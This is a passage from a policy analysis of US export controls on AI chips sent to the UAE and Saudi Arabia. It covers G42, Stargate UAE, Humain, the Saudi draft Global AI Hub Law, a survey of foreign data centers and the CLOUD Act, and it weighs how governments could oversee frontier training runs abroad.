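Under this rule, an approved entity can train a model of any size, with any amount of compute, without telling BIS, testing the model, or admitting an outside evaluator. BIS is trying to prevent certain forbidden uses and diversion, in which chips reach someone who should not have them. These are reasonable aims for an export control agency, but a developer can satisfy them fully and still train a dangerous model.

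The closest thing to a condition on training is a policy BIS announced in May 2025. As Covington explains, a supplier may need a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips will train a model for a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, and also knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same test applies to Americans who help with such training. Approval under the UAE rule does not override that test.

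Whether the policy applies depends on the customer and the purpose, so most training falls outside it. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi that turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the policy would not apply unless OpenAI was training it for a party from one of those countries. The policy also gives BIS no regular source of information, because a supplier has to ask for a license only when it has reason to suspect a problem.

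Suppliers must keep shipment records, which help BIS establish how many chips went to a company but not how the company used them.

The rule also removes a convenient way to set safety conditions. When a company needs a license, BIS can attach terms to it, such as the security and reporting requirements it set for G42 in November 2025. The July rule does not repeat those requirements or state whether they still apply. BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications for all kinds of goods by a total of about 50 a year.

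### What the governments may have agreed privately

Stricter terms may exist in documents that the governments have not published. The US State Department has referred to G42's work on "jointly agreed security and governance requirements", according to The National (2026), so at least some agreement exists beyond the public summary. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export control lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders do not know everything the two governments have agreed or how the deals are linked.

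Some of the requirements are known in outline. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (May 2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" for Emirati organizations that buy controlled US technology. Al Otaiba promised regular audits, outside validation and "active oversight" by both governments. The State Department called the system operational after a meeting in March 2026. Chavez also reports that the US government was expected to require activity logs and inspection rights, and to forbid Chinese technology and personnel. These were expectations from 2025, not published license terms.

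The most detailed arrangement covers only Microsoft, which signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement with G42 when it invested in the company in 2024. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, and they have not released the text. According to Chavez, it includes identity checks to exclude Chinese customers, a joint compliance committee that should meet every quarter, financial penalties, and arbitration in London. It appears to cover only the computing that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers. Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE.

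G42 is also developing a "common operating picture" for US officials. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster, and even every token (a small piece of the text a model processes). US officials could then check in real time that only authorized users had access. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, calls it "a voluntary framework" covering clusters that G42 owns and uses, so it might not cover Oracle's machines.

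If the system works as the embassy claims, it might help with safety as well as export control, because a training run that occupied tens of thousands of chips for weeks would be hard to miss in a record of workloads. But the system is voluntary, so G42 could presumably withdraw, and neither government appears to have said that officials would use it to look for large training runs. None of the reported terms requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

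### How much leverage the chips provide

The United States could withhold new chips, replacements for broken ones, and renewal of G42's approval. The license requirement also covers some of the chips' software and technical information. This gives the United States considerable leverage because, according to EnterpriseAM, no competitor yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, for training. Buying from AMD or Qualcomm would not help the UAE, since both need the same US approvals.

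But the United States cannot recall chips already in Abu Dhabi unless the Emiratis help. If G42 received chips at the reported rate of 100,000 a year, about 74,000 would arrive during its 270 days of approval. On the same assumptions as for Stargate's first phase, these would be enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three months. The actual number of chips could be higher, because the rule has no cap, or lower, because Nvidia's supply is limited.

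Denying new chips is also too slow to stop a particular training run. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days, less than half the time the Secretary of Commerce has to decide on one new applicant. The harm to the company comes later, when a cluster that receives no new chips becomes too small for the largest training runs. The threat of refusal could therefore influence a company that wants to keep training frontier models for years, but it would have much less effect on one that needs only a single run.

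This limit matters most for a cluster that G42 owned and operated, where Washington would have no OpenAI or Oracle to give orders to.

Using this leverage would also harm US interests. UAE investors have put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and the US private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and want it to keep receiving chips. The United States also has military bases in the UAE. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the large US cloud companies and the Gulf, and that he finds a complete policy reversal hard to imagine. Emirati officials may well conclude that Washington would refuse new chips over smuggling to China but not over a missing safety test.

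The US government may want to use the April 2027 renewal for other purposes. EnterpriseAM suggests that the renewal could let Washington reconsider the arrangement if chips or technology reach China, give it leverage in talks about Emirati investment, or be a step toward an American stake in G42. The government would have to weigh safety conditions against these aims.

BIS could still impose such conditions. Around the 2024 US election, Transformer reported that Tim Fist, who helped write an Institute for Progress report on AI's power needs, saw conditional access to chips as a possible basis for international governance of AI. BIS had just opened a program that gave approved foreign data centers easier access to chips if they first met security standards. In April 2027, BIS could likewise renew G42's approval only if the company agreed to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and let a safety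 institute test the resulting models. The eight US companies have no renewal date, so BIS would have to amend the rule to require the same of them.

### The dispute over building in the Gulf

Supporters of the deal argue that the data centers will remain under American management. In the US Department of Commerce's May 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that US companies would operate the data centers and offer American-managed cloud services across the region. This is a good argument for Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle are to run the cluster, but a weaker one for the July rule, which lets G42 and the Emirati armed forces receive chips without requiring an American operator.

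The other main argument is that if the United States refuses, the Gulf states will turn to China. Transformer raised this possibility in 2024, and added that a lack of new sites could also slow US AI companies. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, doubts that the United States can win the AI race without partners with so much capital and energy. He now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE. Chavez also sees value in tying Gulf infrastructure to US technology, but warns that without effective oversight and lasting leverage, the projects could become American "in name only".

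Chinese chips would be a poor substitute for Nvidia's in frontier training today. They might be good enough to run finished models, which is what most Gulf customers probably want. The argument about China is therefore stronger for commercial and political influence than for frontier training.

Critics mainly worry that the United States is moving a strategic asset somewhere it cannot protect. In 2024, Sam Altman reportedly turned from the UAE to American sites after officials in Washington objected to building such important technology in the Middle East. Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called offshoring data centers to a conflict-prone region "a major unforced error" that would be difficult to reverse (The National, 2025). Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 made their argument about location more convincing.

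The National presents the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge as the country's answer to these concerns. The money may help the United States build more at home, but it does not make a data center in Abu Dhabi safer.

A second concern is model theft. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that developers would find it "significantly harder" to secure their weights abroad. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said of the July rule that the UAE had been a good partner against Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data center secure. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, rejected some of the commentary as inaccurate. The company says the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The Regulated Technology Environment gives that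 position some support, but outsiders cannot judge the system without seeing its audits.

Few of the critics discuss safety oversight, but the researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the more computing is outside the United States, the less influence Washington has over whether people use it responsibly. Washington may lose little influence over an American developer if US law still applies to the company abroad. It loses more over G42, an Emirati developer, because the rule gives G42 more computing without requiring any US say in how it trains its models.

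Some members of Congress also question the motives for the deal. Shortly before Trump's second term began, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said at a hearing in July that this could be an illegal exchange of money for favors. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, replied that he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or the company's executives. The White House denies any conflict of interest. If Congress investigates, it might obtain some of the unpublished terms.

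### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks on the location of exported chips. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on December 4, 2026, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version of the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

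The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or counting advanced chips abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that a House committee approved in March. That version allows several methods, including on-site audits and software that checks a chip's location by exchanging signals with it, and gives the Commerce Department up to one year to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that limit and Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the checks might not begin until December 2027, eight months after G42's current approval ends. Many of the chips for Stargate UAE could arrive before the checks begin.

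Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones. A dishonest owner could prepare for an expected visit. This is a serious problem if the owner is hiding a few hundred smuggled chips, but less serious for a cluster of 100,000, which nobody could move or replace overnight.

In the week of Eastland's report, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can record the location of chips for US government audits. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, which may include Core42. Nvidia's industry group had previously argued that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible.

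An accurate count would also help a safety regulator estimate how quickly a site could complete a large training run, but not determine whether anyone had started one.

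## Saudi Arabia: Humain and the draft law on foreign jurisdiction in data centers

Saudi Arabia began 2026 with US approval for the same number of chips as G42. Unlike the UAE, it still depends on a license that the US can revoke. It has also drafted a law under which a foreign country's law would apply inside some Saudi data centers. This could place training runs there under another state's safety rules, or leave a run that no government inspects.

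### What Humain has built and financed

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, the company that leads the Saudi program. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51% of it. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has owned the other 49% since November 1, 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. A government order to Humain would therefore come from its owners.

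Humain wants 1.7 gigawatts of data centers in 2027, 3 by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The projects with known details are much smaller, apart from one with Elon Musk's xAI:

| Project | Size | Intended user | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Nvidia and AMD systems | No figure published | Saudi government bodies and companies | Running |
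| Nvidia B300 systems | 14 MW, about 6,000 chips | Humain's cloud customers | Installation due to start by December |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | 50 MW, about 15,000 chips | An unnamed US client | Planned for June 2027 |
| More Vera Rubin systems | 20 MW, about 6,000 chips | Humain's cloud customers | Planned for July or August 2027 |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 MW of a 360 MW first phase | Nebius, for up to 50 MW | Under construction |
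| Data center with xAI | About 500 MW | xAI | Announced in November 2025 |

The plans for Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, still need final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The developer DataVolt will own and operate the Oxagon site. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed only a preliminary agreement there, and capacity is due to arrive in stages from the last quarter of 2027. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028 for the same 100 megawatts.

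Amazon also committed $5.3 billion in 2024 to at least three Saudi data centers, according to Transformer. In November 2025, it announced a plan with Humain for up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh.

Humain has raised only a small part of the money it needs. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion. Arab News describes loans from the state's National Infrastructure Fund totaling at most $667 million. Less than half would buy chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and the rest would pay for substations and grid connections that could later serve up to a gigawatt. Humain plans to sign up customers before it builds, then use their contracts to attract investors.

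### Which tenants could train there

The smaller projects are poorly suited to frontier training. On the same assumptions as for Stargate UAE, the 6,000 B300 chips would take about 22 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and three years to repeat the Grok 4 run. If a Vera Rubin chip trains models twice as fast as a GB300, the unnamed US client could reach 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks and repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over seven months.

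The xAI project, like a 500-megawatt site in the UAE, could repeat Grok 4's training run in under four weeks. xAI trains its own models, so it is the most obvious candidate for a frontier training run in Saudi Arabia, though it could also use the site to serve customers.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says that the company's new chips will help customers train advanced models as well as run them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إنفيديا» توسعان تعاونهما في السعودية بقدرة 84 ميغاواط* ("Humain and Nvidia expand their cooperation in Saudi Arabia with 84 megawatts"). But the first customers have more modest needs. Adobe, for example, will use Humain's Qualcomm chips to caption regional data, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

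Nebius is harder to assess because it rents chips to other companies. A developer from a third country could train a model at Oxagon as a customer of Nebius, which would be a customer of Humain. The Saudi operator might know only that Nebius was using 50 megawatts.

### A license instead of a status

The UAE now has a standing place in US export rules, while Humain has a license. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that the US government can revoke that license for a particular product or user, and that she thinks Saudi access "may be ephemeral."

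Park's main explanations are defense ties and compliance. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status it shares only with India. It also has a compliance arrangement with a resident BIS officer, and it is unclear whether Humain has anything similar. Links to China do not clearly distinguish the two countries, since Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023 and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

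The Commerce Department has said little publicly about the license's conditions except that they cover security and reporting. It has not explained what Humain must report, how often, or whether the reports cover training. No public document suggests that Humain or its customers must let anyone test a model.

Still, safety conditions are better attached to a license than to a standing status, because BIS can set new terms each time a company applies. Humain will probably have to apply again. If BIS counts each Vera Rubin chip as two GB300s, the 21,000 planned for 2027 would count as 42,000, more than the 35,000 approved in 2025. The US client might get its own license for its share, but BIS could set conditions on that too. The exemption that lets xAI, Microsoft and six other US companies receive chips in the UAE does not extend to Saudi Arabia.

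BIS could, for instance, require Humain to report any customer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If Humain broke the condition, BIS could revoke the license, though that would only stop further deliveries.

### Whether anyone will buy the training capacity

These questions matter less if nobody trains frontier models in Saudi Arabia. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks doubts that the kingdom will find enough customers. He writes that the leading US laboratories have committed most of their training to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom through 2027, leaving only marginal runs for other places. The training deals Saudi Arabia has announced are small, and its inference contracts are much larger.

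Cheap electricity is unlikely to change this. Marks gives Saudi rates of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a US industrial average near 9. The Grok 4 run would have used roughly 420 million kilowatt-hours, based on Epoch AI's chip-hours and 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Moving it to Saudi Arabia would have saved about $16 million to $18 million, less than 4% of the run's cost of about $490 million. KAPSARC, a Saudi research center, estimates that cheap power cuts the lifetime cost of a data center by 30%, which is hard to reconcile with that saving. Saudi rates may also rise, because KAPSARC finds that AI could use up to 11.6% of the country's electricity by 2030.

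Speed is a better reason to go. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Transformer in 2024 that the Gulf states have a record of building power plants fast, while US developers were struggling with permits and a shortage of power. Most Saudi capacity would come online in late 2027 or 2028, when the commitments Marks describes begin to run out. Marks's doubt is therefore convincing for 2027 but weaker after that, unless the laboratories sign new contracts elsewhere first.

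Poor security is a disadvantage for Saudi Arabia as a place to train frontier AI. On October 10, 2026, Houthi forces attacked Riyadh's main airport and killed at least 13 people, and the government postponed its annual investment conference to 2027.

Marks thinks Chinese laboratories would be the natural customers, since they are short of chips. Humain has promised not to build with Chinese technology, but it could rent American chips to Chinese companies without breaking that promise. The US government would probably object, and Humain might have to choose between those customers and its license.

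### The draft Global AI Hub Law

Laboratories also have legal reasons to hesitate about training models in Saudi Arabia. Marks asks whose law would govern the weights of a model that a US company trained there, and whether the Saudi government could block a US demand to disclose the model. A Saudi draft law would partly settle these questions.

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), a Saudi regulator, published the draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025, and took comments for a month. Its stated purpose is to attract investment in data centers and AI (CST, 2025). The government does not appear to have adopted the draft. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still listed it as not enacted in May 2026 and noted that, despite its title, the draft does not regulate AI.

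The draft would create "hubs". A hub is a data center, or a physically separate and clearly marked part of one, where foreign law governs some or all of what happens. These are often called data embassies. There are three classes:

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government, the "guest country" | An approved company | An approved company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
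| Who uses it | Only that government | The company or its subscribers | The company's customers |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customer content, that of the customer's home state |
| Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Required | Required | Not necessarily |
| When Saudi officials may step in | Emergencies | Emergencies, unless the parties agree otherwise | When they reasonably see a harmful act against any state |
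| After Saudi Arabia ends the arrangement | Protection continues for the period in the treaty | The same | Protection continues for at least 120 days |

The table's first four rows come mainly from Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) goes through the draft law's articles in order and explains how the protections end.

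A private hub would resemble an embassy. According to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, Saudi officials could enter only for a critical threat, such as a fire or national emergency. Saudi Arabia would promise to protect the hub's connections and resources, and would probably break that promise if it cut the hub's power to stop a training run.

An extended hub matters more for AI companies because a company could run it for its own use. Lawyers disagree about how far its protection goes. Al Tamimi & Company reads the private hub's rules as applying by default, while CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges unclear.

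In a virtual hub, foreign law would cover only "customer content", which includes the software and data that a customer stores or processes there. A foreign court could order someone to produce, disclose or preserve this content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the order once it was final.

Saudi Arabia's cabinet, the Council of Ministers, could end any of these arrangements to protect the country's safety, national security or sovereignty, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

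Until the law takes effect, ordinary Saudi law applies, and it may become stricter. In October 2026, the Saudi data authority proposed requiring companies to store personal data inside the kingdom, though they could still transfer it abroad under existing rules (Akin, *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations*, 2026).

### The Estonian data embassy in Luxembourg

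Data embassies have a precedent in Europe. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data center, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM. If an attack destroyed the originals, Estonia would still have its records. No Gulf state has a data embassy yet.

The closest Saudi equivalent to Estonia's databases in Luxembourg is the private hub, since a government uses it for its own data. A frontier training cluster would be much harder for a host to accept. Luxembourg knows roughly what the Estonian databases contain, even though it cannot read them. If Saudi Arabia hosted a frontier training run, it would be agreeing not to inspect a model whose dangers neither it nor its guest yet knew.

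A frontier run also needs hundreds of megawatts, while Estonia needs space for some servers. Estonia and Luxembourg are both in the EU, so they share much of their law and a court that can settle disputes. Saudi Arabia and the United States would have to write equivalent rules into a treaty. Marks told EnterpriseAM that even the simpler request, to run sensitive work on another country's territory where the host cannot see it, is "a big ask".

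### A US developer in an extended hub

If the United States became a guest country and xAI ran an extended hub, US law would govern the hub, and the US government would have to ensure that xAI complied. For safety, this duty is the most useful part of the draft. If US law required developers to report and test models above 10^26 FLOP, the US government would have promised Saudi Arabia to enforce those rules inside the hub.

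The treaty could also give US inspectors advance permission to enter. The United States would then have almost as much authority over the training run in Saudi Arabia as over one in Texas.

A hub can apply only the guest country's laws. If the United States has no federal rule on testing frontier models, it would have no such rule to enforce there, and Saudi Arabia would already have agreed to keep its own officials out. A training run there would then have less supervision than one in an ordinary Saudi data center, where the Saudi government could at least send inspectors.

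A foreign law applied in a hub would also keep its own limits. Nils Rauer, a German lawyer at Pinsent Masons, hopes a hub could let the EU's AI Act apply in Saudi Arabia without complicated procedures. That would help with duties that cover everything done under European law, but not with those that apply only to models on sale in Europe.

The emergency clause could close part of this gap. O'Connell gives fire and national emergencies as examples, and a dangerous training run does not clearly fit. A treaty could define emergencies to include dangerous training runs, such as one in which the model has attacked other computer systems. Saudi officials would still need someone inside the hub to tell them that such a run was happening.

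### A foreign customer in a virtual hub

A training run in a virtual hub is more likely to go uninspected. Saudi Arabia would not necessarily have to sign a treaty with the customer's home state, so the home state might not have promised to supervise anything.

Which law applies depends on where the customer lives or is incorporated, so a developer could set up a subsidiary in a country with no AI safety law and rent the chips through it. Saudi Arabia decides which foreign states qualify and could prevent this by approving only those that regulate frontier training. But it wants tenants, which gives it a commercial reason not to be so strict.

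It is unclear who the customer is when a reseller such as Nebius is involved. The definition of customer content includes material belonging to the customer's users, so if Nebius counted as the customer, Dutch law might govern a model that a Singaporean company was training.

The meaning of "content" also matters. A model's weights would probably qualify as software or data, but the operator's records of how many chips a customer used, and for how long, might not. If those records stayed under Saudi law, the Saudi government could require Humain to report large runs without reading anything that belonged to the customer. The final law should settle this, because a regulator would need those records to find a run above a compute threshold.

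Stopping the run would be difficult under either country's law. Saudi authorities would enforce a foreign order only once it was final, and an appeal could easily last longer than the training. If Saudi Arabia cancelled the hub's approval instead, the customer would keep its protection for at least 120 days, while a cluster of 100,000 GB300s could repeat the Grok 4 run in 66 days.

The power to act against harm is faster and broader. Saudi authorities could step in if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state". They could plausibly use this power against a model that helps people build biological weapons, but the draft gives them no regular way to learn about such a model. It does call for a register of all hubs and the foreign states connected with them, and the government could add a duty to report large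 training runs to it.

None of this would affect Humain's own models. As a Saudi company training at home, Humain would stay under Saudi law.

### When the chips come with their own conditions

A hub could also interfere with US export controls. Suppose France ran a private hub with Nvidia chips, and the US license for those chips allowed BIS to inspect them. BIS would need consent from France as well as Saudi Arabia, because Saudi Arabia would have promised France to keep outsiders away.

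In a virtual hub, the courts and authorities of the customer's home state would have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content. If BIS asked Humain for details of what a Singaporean customer was training, Humain could answer that only Singapore may order it to disclose them.

BIS can avoid both problems by refusing to license chips for any hub unless the treaty or the customer's contract admits BIS inspectors and allows the operator to report large training runs. Once the chips are in the hub, BIS would have to negotiate with two governments for the same access.

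## Data centers in other countries: what a survey of 775 sites shows

A developer that found the terms in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh too strict could look for another host. The United States' remaining authority would then depend on who runs the data centers in the rest of the world and how they get their chips. To study who runs them, Richardson and colleagues surveyed 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States in August 2025.

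### How the researchers found and counted the projects

In mid-2024, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear, and they reviewed every entry themselves.

The wording of the question probably affected the results. Governments tend to use "sovereign" for projects they promote, so the search may have missed ordinary commercial data centers, including some that US cloud companies run.

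A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. The researchers started with a list of well-known providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and Orange, and checked what each one did in each project. By this definition, Stargate UAE would count as US-operated because of Oracle's role, even though G42 is building it and probably owns the chips.

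The survey has less information about chip origin because most projects had not published their hardware suppliers or number of chips. Every AI project that had disclosed its chips used US designs. This suggests that US export controls could reach almost everywhere, although a project with Chinese chips might be less willing to disclose them.

To compare large and small projects, the researchers weighted each one by its reported investment, which totaled $360 billion. Investment is only a rough measure of computing capacity, because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. The total includes both planned and finished projects, and 12% of all projects, and 30% of those in Malaysia, had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks.

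### Who operates them

US companies operate only 18% of the projects, but these are worth 48% of the total investment:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic companies in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
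| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The other 52% of the investment has no known US operator. Richardson and colleagues warn that if export controls failed there, the United States would have few other ways to regulate those data centers. But the researchers could attribute only about 16% of the investment to operators from other countries, and the operators of the remaining 36% or so are unknown. The US share could therefore be anywhere between 48% and 84%. If US companies are as common among the unknown operators as among the known ones, it is about 75%.

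The same problem affects the countries the paper names as beyond the reach of US operators. In India, Taiwan, South Korea, South Africa and similar countries, the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable US or Chinese operator. Some of these projects were only planned, and their owners may since have signed contracts with Amazon or Google.

Elsewhere, US operators often have no Chinese competition. They account for all the investment with a known US or Chinese operator in 26 countries, while Chinese operators account for all of it in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. Only five countries, including Saudi Arabia, have both.

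Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start with the 54% located in the United States and add 48% of the remaining 46%. These figures are hard to combine because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centers and the 48% from a sample that includes small government projects. The sample also has little information about China, so the researchers acknowledge that 76% may be too high.

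The survey ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf projects and many other large ones. Adding Stargate UAE's first gigawatt alone, at Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion, would raise the US share from 48% to 53%, which could change the survey's main result.

### What US law can demand from a US operator

The CLOUD Act of March 2018 is the main precedent for giving orders to US operators about data centers abroad. Before it passed, the Supreme Court was about to decide whether a US warrant could make Microsoft hand over communications stored on foreign servers. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. CLOUD Act’s Potential Impact on the GDPR*, the Act made the case moot by stating that the law extends to data held abroad.

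The central provision, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (Justia, 2021), requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose a customer's communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The law covers companies that provide "computer processing services" as well as storage (GovInfo), so it could plausibly apply to a cloud company that rents out chips for training.

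Suppose a US cloud company runs a data center in South Korea and rents 50,000 chips to a Korean developer. With the right warrant or court order, US investigators could obtain the customer's name, its bills and a log of its chip use. They could then estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the hours used. If the operator were not a US company, they would have to ask the Korean government for help.

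The host country's law may forbid the operator to comply with a foreign order. Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises a foreign order to transfer personal data only if it rests on an international agreement. SoftwareSeni's *How the US CLOUD Act and FISA 702 Create Legal Exposure*, a software company's account, concludes that a US provider cannot satisfy both US law and the GDPR. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, describes a similar conflict with the EU's Data Act. The conflict may be less complete than these accounts suggest. Cross-Border Data Forum's *When Does GDPR Act as a Blocking Statute* treats it as depending on whether the particular transfer has a lawful basis in European law.

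The CLOUD Act gives providers a narrow way to challenge a demand. According to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, the provider must reasonably believe that the target is neither a US person nor a US resident, that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the host country's law, and that the host country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The court must then decide whether the interests of justice favor changing or cancelling the demand. Oracle could not use this procedure to challenge a demand for OpenAI's records in Abu Dhabi, because OpenAI is a US company.

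The GDPR would probably be a smaller obstacle for AI training than for emails, because a record that a company used 50,000 chips for two months contains little personal data. But a host country could write a broader prohibition, and Saudi Arabia's draft law would apply one to everything a foreign customer stores or processes in a virtual hub.

### Why access to data is not control of training

The CLOUD Act would still do little to help a government supervise a training run. Investigators have to know which provider and customer to ask about, and they need legal grounds for asking. If no law restricts large training runs, they can't request data just because someone has started one.

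The Act also covers only information the operator holds, so it does not require the operator to calculate how many FLOP a customer used or find out what kind of model the customer is training. The operator might hand over a copy of the weights, but the copy would be useless for testing if the customer had encrypted the weights and kept the key.

Most importantly, the Act gives officials no power to stop a training run. An operator could hand over all its records and continue training. A run of a few weeks might be over before officials had obtained a warrant and dealt with any challenge.

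The Act shows that Congress can extend a US company's duties to its foreign data centers by saying so in a statute. Congress could use similar wording to make US operators report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or suspend a run if a regulator ordered it. Host governments would probably object more strongly to a suspension than to a request for records, because a suspension would interrupt work in their own territory. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with the host countries.

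### Which countries need a license for chips

If a data center has no US operator, US authority over it depends mainly on its chips, but buyers in most countries do not need a license for them.

The worldwide license requirement of January 2025 came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. After the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, BIS kept applying the requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

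BIS also enforced the requirement for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated. A Chinese company's subsidiary in South Korea would need a license even though a Korean company would not. This restriction dates from 2023, but the May 2025 announcement left exporters unsure whether it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A year later, BIS confirmed that the restriction did still apply in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

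On November 19, 2026, a new rule replaced this policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries whose buyers now need a license, up from about 40. For the main hosts and possible hosts, the position in December 2026 is:

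| Destination | Local buyer | US-headquartered buyer |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea and most of Europe | No license | No license |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License | No license, provided that BIS receives monthly reports |
| UAE | License, with likely approval, unless BIS has approved the buyer | No license for eight named companies |
| Saudi Arabia | License | License |

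The repeal also ends two controls that might have been useful for safety. One would have required licenses to export the weights of some advanced models, although BIS never enforced it. The other was a program for approving foreign data centers in advance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists both among the provisions the new rule removes.

### A rule for chips already abroad

The November rule also affects countries whose buyers otherwise need no license. A supplier now needs one if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies from China, Macau or other D:5 countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates from a chip's speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

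This limit is far below what a frontier training run needs. At 35% utilization, 750 H100s would take more than 14 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 12 years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company that rented enough chips abroad for a frontier run would exceed the limit many times over, but a Korean or Emirati developer could train a model of the same size without triggering the rule.

The rule can apply to chips that a data center installed long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the chips' owner needs new permission if it starts to serve a restricted customer above the limit. Until now, the exporter's main power has been to refuse the next shipment. If BIS can also regulate how customers use installed chips, it could in principle write a similar rule for any training run above a compute threshold, regardless of the developer's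 nationality.

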